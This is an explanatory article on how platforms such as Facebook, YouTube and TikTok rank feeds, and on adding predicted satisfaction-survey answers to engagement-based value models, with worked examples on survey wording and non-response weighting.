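# Ranking feeds by surveyed satisfaction and long-term value instead of raw engagement

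## How feeds are ranked and why platforms questioned engagement

A feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram or YouTube shows a user who opens the app. Software called a recommender system chooses and orders the items for each person at each visit. On most large platforms, that order depends mainly on predicted engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching. Platforms collect engagement data in enormous quantities at little extra cost, but the data records only what people do, and people spend a fair amount of time on their phones in ways they later regret. Since 2012, several platforms have added other signals to their rankings. Some come from surveys that ask users about a particular post or video. Others are current measures that help predict whether a user will still be returning months later.

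### From a thousand candidates to one list

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, describe how Facebook ranks posts for an imaginary user called Juan. Since Juan last logged in, his friends, Groups and Pages have published more than a thousand posts that could appear in his feed. Facebook gathers these, along with older posts that it ranked for him last time but that he never scrolled down to. After integrity checks, a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500. Larger neural networks, which need too much computing power to run on every post, score each of those 500, and Facebook sorts them by score. A last pass adjusts the mix so that Juan does not get one video after another. This all takes about a second, while the app loads.

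Instagram's Explore page is harder to rank because it draws on billions of items. Meta (2023) described a system in which several sources each retrieve a few hundred candidates. One method represents every user and item as a list of numbers, trained so that users' lists are close to those of items they are likely to engage with, and then retrieves the nearest items. A light model ranks thousands of candidates, a heavy model scores the best 100, and a final step removes or demotes potentially harmful posts and can keep one author from appearing twice in a row. Meta's *Ranking and Content* currently describes a similar sequence for Facebook's feed, except that Facebook adds recommended posts after scoring.

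A new signal added only at the last stage of ranking can reorder the few hundred items that got that far, but it cannot bring back a video that an earlier, less compute-intensive model dropped.

### The ranking formula

The score comes from a formula that many platforms call a value model. On most platforms, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), it mainly takes the estimated chance of each thing the user might do with the item, multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. For a user *u* and a candidate item *i*:

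$$s(u,i)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,p_j(u,i)$$

- $s(u,i)$ is the score. The platform sorts the candidates by it, highest first.
- $j$ numbers the $n$ kinds of action that the platform predicts: click, like, comment and so on.
- $p_j(u,i)$ is the prediction for action $j$ if user $u$ sees item $i$. Usually it is a probability between 0 and 1, sometimes an expected amount such as seconds of viewing.
- $w_j$ is the weight, the number that fixes how much action $j$ counts. It is positive for actions the platform wants more of and negative for actions it treats as complaints.

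Meta's 2023 example formula for ranking Explore adds the weighted probabilities of a click and a like, then subtracts the weighted probability that the user taps "see less". Documentation for X's 2026 algorithm describes the same kind of weighted sum over likes, replies, reposts and clicks. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a weighted sum for Instagram Feed too, but notes that the deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms.

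Lada and colleagues imagine that a user named Juan is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. To use invented numbers, he might have a 20% chance of liking the video and a 1% chance of commenting on it, against 10% and 4% for the article. If likes and comments both have weight 1, the video scores 0.21 and the article 0.14. If the comment weight rises to 5, the same predictions put the article ahead, 0.30 to 0.25.

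A feed can be personal even if the weights are the same for everybody, because the predictions differ from person to person. Lada and colleagues note that an action a person rarely takes has a predicted probability close to zero, so it has almost no effect on that person's ranking. In a 2021 post on its recommendation system, YouTube said that it does not follow a set formula and that the importance of each signal depends on the viewer, so shares count for little from somebody who shares everything.

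Engineers set the weights largely by experiment. Meta uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method that tries sets of weights on live users and chooses the next set based on the results so far. The engineers choose a metric to raise and set limits on how far other metrics may fall, and the search can take more than a month. Many firms would like to raise retention, meaning whether and how often users come back, which they measure by daily active users, sessions or next-day returns. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) found no agreed method for choosing the weights that raise it most. Their paper grew out of a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff of seven major platforms, and it is a good public guide to how the firms think about these choices. They write that experiments have to be large and long,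 so a firm can test only a few of the possible combinations. Past usage data gives more precise estimates but mixes the effect of an action with differences between the people who take it.

### Four levels at which a firm can pursue a goal

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" or "optimises for satisfaction" is ambiguous, and this confuses much public argument about feeds. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels.

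| Level | How the firm uses it | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | A target for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout goal | A team's target over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout | Change in views, daily active users or quality |
| Launch test | An experiment of 1 to 2 weeks that informs the decision to ship a feature | Change in clicks, views or quality |
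| Term in the ranking formula | An ingredient of each item's score | Predicted click, predicted quality |

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom the firm keeps on the old system so that it can measure the long-run effect of a change. It can detect users leaving in the third month, which a two-week test would miss.

A platform can add users' stated opinions to its ranking formula without changing the goal of the ranking. Meta did this with Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Meta trained a model to predict how users would answer a question about how well a video matched their interests, and fed the model's output into the final ranking formula. The goal was still to have people come back, and Meta claims improvements in its "tier 0" retention metrics for every deployment.

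YouTube's descriptions of its algorithm do not make clear whether satisfaction is the aim or a means to retention. Its help page for creators gives "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the algorithm's two goals. Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work* quotes Alves, a YouTube employee, as saying that the company maximises long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back". Satisfaction and retention will often favour the same choices, so a firm's priority shows only when they conflict.

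### What a click or an hour of viewing leaves out

Platforms built these formulas around engagement because it gives feedback on every post, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. A company may want revenue, satisfied users or a healthier public debate, but none of those goals determines which post should come third in one person's feed, so platforms use engagement as a proxy for them. Ranking by engagement also works by the firms' own measures. Several platforms told the workshop that users kept on chronological feeds for months or years spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of engagement, since the ranked feeds also used quality filters and other terms in the formula.

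Clicks were the first measure to prove inadequate. YouTube gives the example of a viewer in 2011 who wants Wimbledon highlights, clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise them, and gets a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer tries another video, with the same result. Each failure counts as a click, so ranking by clicks gives misleading thumbnails more exposure and other video makers a reason to copy them. In *YouTube Now*, YouTube's announcement of the switch to watch time, Meyerson conceded that the old design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for holding viewers. He reasoned that if people watch more, they must be happier with what they have found. Shortly afterward, he mentioned that longer viewing also brings more revenue.

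By 2021, YouTube was saying in a post that not all watch time is equal. The writer gave the example of his own late nights watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, which would count as successes if measured by watch time.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model that experience in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They start with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties it may love chips or may be hoping the host will move the bowl, but a host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it. In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item, the impulsive self continues automatically with probability *p*. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to continue. The deliberate self still wants more with probability *q* after each item. Items have an average value of *v* to it until it has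 had enough, and no value after that. For every item, including those after that point, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

On average, a session holds 1/(1 − *q*) items that the user values, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) items watched on impulse alone. Suppose *q* = 0.9, *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. With *p* = 0.5, a session runs to 11 items and leaves the user 9 units better off. If more compulsive content raises *p* to 0.9, the session lengthens to 19 items and the gain shrinks to 1. At *p* = 0.95 the session would run to 29 items at a loss of 9, so the deliberate self, which decides whether to open the app, stays away. Engagement therefore rises with *p* until the user quits. If instead *p* stays at 0.5 and *q* rises to 0.95, because the user wants more of what is on offer, the session lengthens to 21 items and the gain rises to 19. A firm that logs only session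 length sees 19 items in one case and 21 in the other, and cannot tell that the second user gains far more.

This result comes from a model, not a measurement. In the model, the platform already sincerely wants its users to be happy, so better intentions would not fix the problem.

Another defect of engagement predictions is that they partly measure the viewer's general habits. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. When a ranking score adds up many predictions, likes therefore get extra weight on every post shown to someone who likes often.

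There is direct evidence, at least for news, that what people say they want differs from what they choose to do. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults had curated themselves with a feed that maximised engagement. The curated feeds overlapped with it less than randomly ordered feeds did, so participants tended to give a lower rank to content that engagement ranking favours, rather than being indifferent to it. The gap is probably widest for news, because that is where people have the firmest ideas about what they ought to read.

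### Induced preference change

So far, this section has considered whether the platform correctly identifies what a user wants, assuming those wants are fixed. But rankings may also change what a user wants or believes, which is called induced preference change.

Induced preference change is a change in someone's tastes or beliefs that would not have happened without the ranking. A feed that shows a football fan more highlights is serving an existing taste. But the ranking might begin to mix in clips of fans raging about referees because those clips hold viewers longer, and after three months the same person might find plain highlights dull and believe that most referees are crooked. The ranking induced this change unless something else, such as friends at the pub, would have caused it anyway. The viewing log alone is not enough to tell, because the person may have watched more referee clips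 only because the feed offered more of them. Induced changes are not necessarily harmful, since a feed can also give someone a lasting love of jazz.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a user's preferences would change without the recommender's influence by modeling how they would change if it chose items at random. They call these changes natural preference shifts. They also observe that ordinary engagement metrics assign no value, good or bad, to changes in preferences, so a system that completely overwrote a user's tastes would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

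### What the platforms changed, and when

- 2012: YouTube adds watch time to clicks in its recommendations, and views drop by 20% at once.
- 2018: Facebook adopts Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), a points system that weights comments, reactions, reshares and messages above likes.
- 2019: a paper by YouTube engineers documents a ranking system that uses predicted answers to satisfaction surveys. By 2021 the company is describing "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five.
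- 2021: Facebook says that it surveys users on whether a post was worth their time and takes the answers into account in ranking.
- January 2026: Meta describes the survey model for Reels.

In most of these cases, platforms added the new signal to the engagement signals rather than replacing them. YouTube's 2021 post lists clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes as signals that "build on each other", and its current help page still lists survey responses alongside watch history, likes and shares. MSI is itself made up of engagement signals, weighted differently. Research follows a similar pattern. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) targets long-term user satisfaction but still relies on predictions of short-term behaviour, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) proposes aligning a ranking with sparse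 questionnaire answers while keeping the dense record of clicks, viewing and skips. Meta says that on Reels, a high predicted survey score gives a video a "modest boost" and a low one leads to a demotion. A video that users would rate poorly can therefore still rank first if its predicted watching and sharing are high enough to outweigh the demotion.

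## What the surveys ask and what an answer measures

Meta boosts videos on Reels based on a prediction of how a viewer would answer one particular survey question, and a different question would lead it to boost different videos. Platforms have tried many questions, and the table gives some of the main ones. The wordings come from the companies' own posts, Cunningham and colleagues, a report that Arab News carried in late 2017 and, for TikTok, *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the company's engineers.

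| Platform and date | Question or possible answers | What the answer is about | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2017 | A video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst" | Enjoyment, compared with other videos | Arab News |
| YouTube, 2021 | One to five stars | Enjoyment | YouTube |
| Facebook, 2020 | Is this kind of post good for the world? | Effect on others | Cunningham and colleagues |
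| Facebook, 2021; Instagram, 2023 | Is this post worth your time? | Value in hindsight | Cunningham and colleagues |
| TikTok, 2024 | I like it, neither, I don't like it | Enjoyment | Yu and colleagues |
| TikTok, 2024 | Is this video suitable for TikTok? | Acceptability | Yu and colleagues |
| Facebook Reels, 2026 | How well does this video match your interests? (1 to 5) | Fit with existing interests | Meta |

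Platforms usually show such questions to a random sample of users. Likes and comments come disproportionately from a small minority of very active users, so a random sample gives a fairer picture, provided the people sampled answer. Survey answers can also clarify what a like means. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at the Grammys might care about the singer, the awards or the dress. Facebook has also paid a "feed quality panel" to rate the items in their own feeds, according to testimony published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021).

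### Enjoyment

McFadden, a YouTube engineer, traced the 2017 question to a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was very good, but nothing in YouTube's data showed how much he had liked it. The company began surveying nearly 10 percent of its users and put less emphasis on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people press for different reasons. Answers to the 2017 question depend on what else the person has been watching. An ordinary video might count as one of the best after a dull week but about average after a good one.

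Star ratings have no such built-in comparison. Under the 2021 system, time spent on a video counts as valued watch time only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Suppose a viewer watches a match replay for 30 minutes and gives it three stars, a lecture for 20 minutes and gives it four, and a sketch for 10 minutes and gives it five. The valued watch time is 30 of the 60 minutes. The replay is excluded, just as it would be with one star, and the lecture counts for twice as much as the sketch despite its lower rating, because the viewer watched it for twice as long. The measure leaves out time that people did not value, but among videos that pass the cut-off it still favours those that people watch for longer. YouTube also asks people to explain high and low ratings, for instance whether they found a video inspirational or meaningful.

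Tubefilter (2021) reported how Goodrow, the executive who wrote YouTube's post on recommendations, answered a question about whether watching half of a five-minute video is better or worse than watching three minutes of a ten-minute one. He said that satisfaction matters most after responsibility, so the answer depends on which video the viewer is more likely to find satisfying.

Instagram said in 2021 that it asks people whether they find a reel entertaining or funny. TikTok seems to have started later. The December 2021 testimony described its ranking as apparently using no survey data, but by late 2024 its engineers were describing two surveys inside the main feed. One offers three answers, "I like it", "neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". To monitor satisfaction, TikTok computes a "survey like rate", the share of all answers that are "I like it", which the engineers say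 correlates strongly with the number of daily active users. To train the model that feeds the ranking, it separates "I don't like it" from the other two answers. If 100 people answer and 50 like a video, 30 are neutral and 20 dislike it, the like rate is 50% but the model learns from a dislike rate of 20%. If a change turned all 20 dislikes into neutral answers, the dislike rate would fall to zero while the like rate stayed at 50%.

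TikTok's other survey is about acceptability. Viewers who answer that a video is unsuitable for the platform, or suitable only for adults, get a second page that asks why. The reasons include sexual suggestiveness, hatefulness, violence, spam and being uninteresting. A viewer can find a video acceptable for TikTok and still never want to see another like it. Facebook's approach to unwanted posts is more personal. In a July 2020 update to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019), the company said it would combine survey answers with actions such as hiding and reporting to predict which posts each person is unlikely to want.

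### Value in hindsight, and fit with interests

A "worth your time" question covers what else the user could have done with that time, which a question about enjoyment leaves out. A person can laugh at a clip and later think the minute was wasted, or find a friend's post about a bereavement worth reading without enjoying it. In the model of chips and impulsive selves from the previous section, this question comes closest to comparing *v*, the value of an item, with *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

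Meta's survey question for Reels asks how well a video fits the viewer's interests, without mentioning an alternative. Meta's post gives two versions, "How well does this video match your interests?" and "To what extent does this video match your interests?". The company says that a good match involves audio, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic, though respondents may well take "interests" to mean only topic. Meta had previously inferred interests by rules of thumb. Survey answers confirmed only 48.3% of the videos that those rules marked as true interests, so Meta decided to train a model on the answers instead.

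Content can match a person's interests without being valuable to them. Somebody trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that betting clips match their interests very well. The answer also reflects the person's interests on the day of the survey, including any changes the feed has caused.

### Good for the world

Facebook first asked users whether they thought Facebook itself "is good for the world", in a prominent box on their home screens that Quartz reported on in the year after the 2016 US election. In 2018 the company surveyed users about publishers. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Facebook's News Survey* printed the full survey, whose two questions asked whether users recognised a list of websites and how much they trusted each one, from "entirely" to "not at all". By 2020 Facebook was asking about individual posts.

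People know better than anyone whether they enjoyed a video, but judging whether a post is good for the world means considering its effects on strangers, and most people will answer from their politics and general knowledge. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the answers still alarmed some Facebook employees, because posts seen by many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". An internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found this pattern especially in the top 1 to 2 percent of posts by reach. Facebook later tested a model that demoted posts likely to get that rating.

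Part of the pattern may be because a post with enormous reach spreads far beyond its intended audience, and outsiders probably judge it more harshly. The finding would still be a concern, because the ranking determines how far a post spreads.

Outside researchers have used the wording too. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *What on social media is bad for the world?* reports that in the latest survey wave it covers, one in three US adults said they had encountered content they considered bad for the world. That figure is the share of people who remember at least one such post, whereas Facebook's is the share of posts that people rate bad for the world. The two can move in opposite directions. If a platform halved the number of bad posts but spread the rest over more people, the first could rise while the second fell.

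### How wording changes the answers

Survey researchers have long known that small changes in wording change people's answers, and staff at several platforms told the workshop that they see this constantly. Users asked whether a post angers them answer quite differently from users asked whether it would anger others. Answers also differ between asking whether they like a post and asking whether it is good for the world. Asking about other people is an old way to get around respondents' reluctance to admit things about themselves, but it also lets them guess, and they may guess wrong.

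Several participants also said it is hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice it hardly separates posts that were somewhat worth it from posts that were very much worth it. In 2018 YouTube addressed the same problem with a survey that offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five options were favourable, so the answers showed differences among the videos people liked.

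If viewers give stars as generously as the participants described, most rated viewing will clear the four-star cut-off for valued watch time. The measure would then filter out obvious failures, such as videos with misleading thumbnails, but do little to separate decent videos from excellent ones. YouTube has not published the distribution of its star ratings, so how often this happens is unknown.

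Companies also choose question wordings based on what the answers will justify. Multiple platforms reported trying questions until they found some that correlated with their existing quality measures. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a firm can find an innocuous question that supports a controversial intervention. They note that former Facebook employees have claimed the company did this with "good for the world," reportedly picking the question because it tracked other measures of misinformation. An internal document from 2020 described the question's purpose as supporting models that demote posts.

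The claim comes from former staff, and it can be read charitably, since a platform that wants to show less misinformation can reasonably look for a question on which its users agree. But if Facebook chose the question because the answers agreed with its misinformation measures, that agreement is not independent evidence that users share the company's view of quality. Users might have disagreed under one of the wordings the company dropped.

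### Why people choose what they rate poorly

In 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that as a post gets closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with it more on average, even when they tell the company afterwards that they don't like it. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for toxic posts. The researchers used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks, and time spent and advertising impressions fell. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity triggers curiosity and that higher engagement need not mean higher welfare.

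Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, offer a simple account of how this can happen. Every item has some enrichment for a given user, meaning whatever the user really wants to get out of it, and some temptation, meaning the pull it has regardless. People choose the item with the highest choice score, and their ratings rise with a feedback score:

$$\text{choice}=\lambda^C\cdot\text{enrichment}+(1-\lambda^C)\cdot\text{temptation}$$

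$$\text{feedback}=\lambda^F\cdot\text{enrichment}+(1-\lambda^F)\cdot\text{temptation}$$

The weights $\lambda^C$ and $\lambda^F$ lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues assume that $\lambda^F$ is larger for every user, because rating something usually takes more reflection than picking it. Their simulations centre on values of about 0.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rating. In an invented example with those weights, a documentary has enrichment 8 and temptation 2, and a clip of people falling off things has enrichment 3 and temptation 9. The choice scores are 3.5 for the documentary and 7.5 for the clip, so the user watches the clip. The feedback scores are 6.5 and 4.5, so the same user would rate the documentary higher. In this model, a survey answer is a better guide to value than a click, but temptation still affects it, lowering the documentary's rating below its enrichment and raising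 the clip's above.

The model assumes a gap between rating and choosing, and the test on real data could not check that assumption. For the test, Anwar and colleagues used 32 million film ratings from MovieLens, a site where people score films, and assumed that temptation had no influence on those ratings. They also had to simulate the choices, since the dataset records no recommendations or clicks.

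In the model, ranking by ratings alone can leave users worse off than ranking by clicks. This happened in simulations where the platform's items were better for users than what they could do elsewhere, but less tempting. Users ignored the recommendations chosen by ratings and did something worse instead. For a student who should be revising, the alternative is better than the platform but less tempting, so tempting recommendations of any sort do harm. A star rating measures what a viewer thought of a video, but not what they would have done instead of watching it.

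Some of the gap between what people say they want and what they get comes from never having got round to changing their settings, rather than from temptation. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large field experiment on Facebook in which a simple interface prompted people to choose their news sources actively. Their Facebook news moved closer to their stated preferences, and its partisan slant fell and stayed lower.

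### What a survey can add to a session log

Kleinberg and colleagues ask what a platform could learn by surveying people about a whole session. In their model, a survey answer stands for what the session was worth to the deliberate self. For sessions of *t* items, the average answer is

$$E[S\mid T=t]=\bar v\,E[N\mid T=t]-Wt$$

Here *S* is the worth of the session, *T* its length and *N* the number of items the user wanted rather than watched on impulse, while $\bar v$ and *W* are the value and the cost per item, as before. The platform sees *T* and not *N*. How many of the *t* items the user wanted depends on the ratio $\beta=q/p$, the deliberate self's chance of wanting more divided by the chance that impulse carries the user on:

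$$E[N\mid T=t]=\frac{t\beta^t}{\beta^t-1}-\frac{1}{\beta-1}\quad(p\neq q)$$

If *p* and *q* are equal, every split of the session is equally likely, and the expected number of wanted items is (*t* + 1)/2.

Two invented sites make the use of this clear. On a lecture site, *q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and a wanted item is worth 2. On a clip site the probabilities are the other way round, *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, and a wanted item is worth 6. *W* is 1 on both. Swapping *p* and *q* makes no difference to the total length, so the two sites have identical session logs, with 11 items on average and the same proportion of short and long visits. But the average visit leaves the lecture viewer 9 units better off and the clip viewer only 1. The survey answers would separate them like this:

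| Session length | Average worth, lecture site | Average worth, clip site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 items | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| 10 items | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 items | 17.5 | −6.5 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general version. Once sessions are long enough, worth rises with length if *q* exceeds *p* and falls if *p* exceeds *q*. If a platform's survey scores rise and then fall as sessions lengthen, it probably has content that people value and also find hard to stop watching. A platform can therefore use a small number of answers to find out whether engagement is a trustworthy guide on its service, and so whether to keep using it. Asking people how long they meant to stay would work in a similar way. Both viewers got 11 items, but the lecture viewer wanted 10 and the clip viewer wanted 2. Regretted time would be a poor target to minimise, though, because it falls to zero when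 everybody leaves.

All this assumes that people can report what a session was worth, but a one-to-five rating of a single video may not capture that. In the model, the eighteenth clip is worthless because the user has had enough, even if nothing is wrong with the clip itself. A viewer could honestly give it five stars at one in the morning and still regret the evening. Some platforms ask about the whole session at the start of the next one, and one of them told the workshop that such questions are a useful halfway point between rating a post and measuring general well-being. In 2023 YouTube had a survey of this broader kind, which asked whether the day's homepage had contained too many spoilers, clickbait videos or celebrities, or too few new topics.

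### Satisfied viewers of false videos

Honest answers about enjoyment can still lead a platform to promote false videos. When YouTube's satisfaction survey became public in 2017, its executives acknowledged that if a user called a video about a faked moon landing one of the best of the week, YouTube would recommend that video and similar ones more widely. Goodrow said the company would love the mechanism to push such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". Chaslot, who had left YouTube's recommendations team in 2013, said that "users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth."

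Goodrow repeated the concession in 2021, using flat-earth videos as the example. In the same post he wrote that surveys show borderline content, YouTube's term for material that comes close to breaking its rules, satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. Both statements can be true. Most people dislike conspiracy videos, so their average survey score will be low. But a personalised system predicts each viewer's answer separately, and it will predict high satisfaction for the few who enjoy such videos.

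Even a question about personal value seems to help users as a whole somewhat. During a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%. The test was short, and the figure comes from internal documents.

A "good for the world" question asks about more than the respondent's own pleasure, but the answer still depends on what the respondent believes. Somebody who believes NASA faked the moon landings may sincerely think a video making that claim does the world good. YouTube instead overrides satisfaction on such subjects. It trains human evaluators to judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful, and what expertise and reputation are behind it. It then uses their judgments to train classifiers that demote borderline videos, including ones their viewers would give five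 stars.

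## Predicting survey answers for videos nobody rated

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports that on the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, about one video view in 200 comes with a satisfaction questionnaire, and viewers respond to fewer than 2% of those. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers, and answers are nearly as scarce on other platforms. But a ranking formula needs a number for every user and every candidate video. Platforms therefore use a survey prediction model, which learns from the few answers collected and estimates how each user would answer about each video. To build it, the platform shows the question at random, corrects for the fact that some people answer more readily than others, simplifies the answers, fits a small model to them and checks it on answers held back from training.

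### Who gets the question

Each day, Meta asks one question about the video a user has just watched in a random share of viewing sessions, which brings in thousands of answers. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that shows surveys uniformly to all users and asks about an item sampled from each person's recent history. The product is unnamed but is probably YouTube, because the paper cites two papers on YouTube's recommendations when explaining how the system orders items.

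Random display matters because people who volunteer a rating choose what to rate. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ratings of randomly selected items had a different distribution from ratings of items people had picked themselves.

However, the display is random only among videos that the feed has already shown, and the model also has to predict answers for videos that never reached the viewer. The timing of the question filters the answers too. Kuaishou asks only after somebody has watched seven seconds or half the video, so that the answer rests on real viewing. This excludes viewers who swipe away after two seconds, who are probably among the least satisfied. *SAQRec* (Zhang et al., 2024), a paper on training recommenders with questionnaire answers, lists the way a platform distributes questionnaires and users' differing attitudes to them as complications.

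### Correcting for who answers

About 2% of people answer the surveys in Google's system. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys, compared with 4.4% for surveys sent by post. The people who answer usually differ from those who don't, and the resulting error is called non-response bias. If they were a random selection, a low response rate would do little harm, since 1,200 answers would be enough to estimate a percentage to within about three points.

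Suppose a platform shows a survey about a video to 20,000 viewers. Among the half who are fans of the channel, 90% are satisfied with the video and 10% answer the survey. Among the other half, who are casual viewers, 40% are satisfied and 2% answer.

| | Fans | Casual viewers | All viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Satisfied viewers | 9,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 (65%) |
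| Answers received | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 900 | 80 | 980 (82%) |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 50 | |
| Weighted "satisfied" answers | 9,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 of 20,000 (65%) |

The raw survey gives 82% when the truth is 65%, because five of every six answers come from fans. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by weighting each answer by one divided by the probability that this kind of viewer answers. A fan's answer then represents 10 fans and a casual viewer's represents 50 casual viewers, which brings the estimate to 65%.

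The corrected estimate is accurate because the example assumes that, within each group, people who answer are as satisfied as people who don't. If satisfied casual viewers instead answer 3% of the time and dissatisfied ones 1.33%, the platform still gets 200 answers from the group, but 120 are now favourable. The group's response rate is still 2% and its weight still 50, so the corrected estimate becomes 75%, ten points too high. The platform could not detect this error from the response rates. Weighting removes only the bias that comes from differences the platform can observe, such as how often someone visits or how many surveys they have answered before.

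There is decent evidence that satisfied users are more likely to answer surveys. Christakopoulou and colleagues sorted survey data by satisfaction score and found that the response rate rose with the score. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) provides evidence from customer service chats, where a model could estimate satisfaction from the transcripts even for customers who gave no rating. Predicted satisfaction averaged 3.62 in the 537 sessions in which the company surveyed the customer and 2.91 in the 8,343 others. The model's developers could check its estimates only against customers who did rate, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

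Non-response also distorts experiments, even when the platform assigns users to the old and new versions at random. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) addresses this problem, starting from the premise that a product change can affect both how people feel and whether they answer. In the example above, a redesign that makes nobody happier but doubles the fans' response rate to 20% would raise the raw satisfaction score from 82% to 85%. A team that watched only that score would launch the redesign as an improvement.

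### Google's response model

Real platforms don't have two tidy groups with known response rates, so they must estimate each person's chance of answering. Christakopoulou and colleagues do this with a neural network that has two outputs. One predicts the satisfaction score and learns only from the answers. The other predicts whether the user will answer at all, and learns from every survey shown, including the 98% or so that people ignored. Both outputs share the same internal description of the user, the item and the context, such as the device and the time of day. The network trains them together, and the second supplies the weights for the first:

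$$L=\sum_{(u,i,c)\,\in\,\text{answers}}\frac{1}{P(\text{answer}\mid u,i,c)}\;\ell\big(s,\hat s\big)$$

Here $s$ is the answer that user $u$ gave about item $i$ in context $c$, $\hat s$ is the model's prediction of it, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows with the difference between them. Training lowers the total $L$. Errors on people who were unlikely to answer add more to $L$, so training does more to reduce them.

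Because only 2% of surveys are answered, a model can be 98% accurate by predicting that nobody ever answers. The researchers therefore trained the response output on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the true rate. The model learned much faster this way and was better at distinguishing answered surveys from ignored ones.

The weights can also become enormous. If the model gives somebody a 0.1% chance of answering, their answer counts a thousand times, and one careless tap can distort the whole model. Christakopoulou and colleagues keep the weights between the inverses of the 75th and 25th percentiles of the predicted response rate. This makes the model steadier but, as they acknowledge, leaves some of the bias. In the fans example, capping the weights at 30 would give an estimate of 71%, between the raw 82% and the true 65%.

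The weighted model made smaller errors than the same model without weights on people unlikely to answer surveys, and did no worse on the others. In a live experiment, Google grouped users by how often they answered surveys. Unsatisfying engagement fell overall, and it fell most in groups with low response rates, the lowest of which answered fewer than 0.84% of surveys. It rose slightly in the group that answered most often, with a response rate between 2.6% and 4.8%. This pattern would be expected if the unweighted model had sacrificed accuracy on everyone else to fit frequent answerers.

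The offline comparison can't show how accurate the predictions are for people who didn't answer, because error can be computed only where an answer exists. Even the "unlikely to answer" group consists of people who answered. The live test is better evidence, though the researchers describe its outcome only as metrics "indicating dissatisfying experience" and don't say how those metrics are calculated.

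### From a five-point scale to yes or no

Meta asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and converts it into two classes before training, which it says makes modelling easier and removes some of the noise in the answers. The Google researchers mention both predicting the raw score and using a satisfaction threshold to split scores into two classes.

The threshold affects which videos score higher. Say ten people rate each of two videos. The first gets five 5s and five 3s, and the second gets ten 4s, so both average 4. If a 4 or above counts as a yes, the first video scores 50% and the second 100%. If only a 5 counts, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 0%. Raising the threshold therefore favours videos that some people love over videos that nobody minds. Meta doesn't give its threshold in its post.

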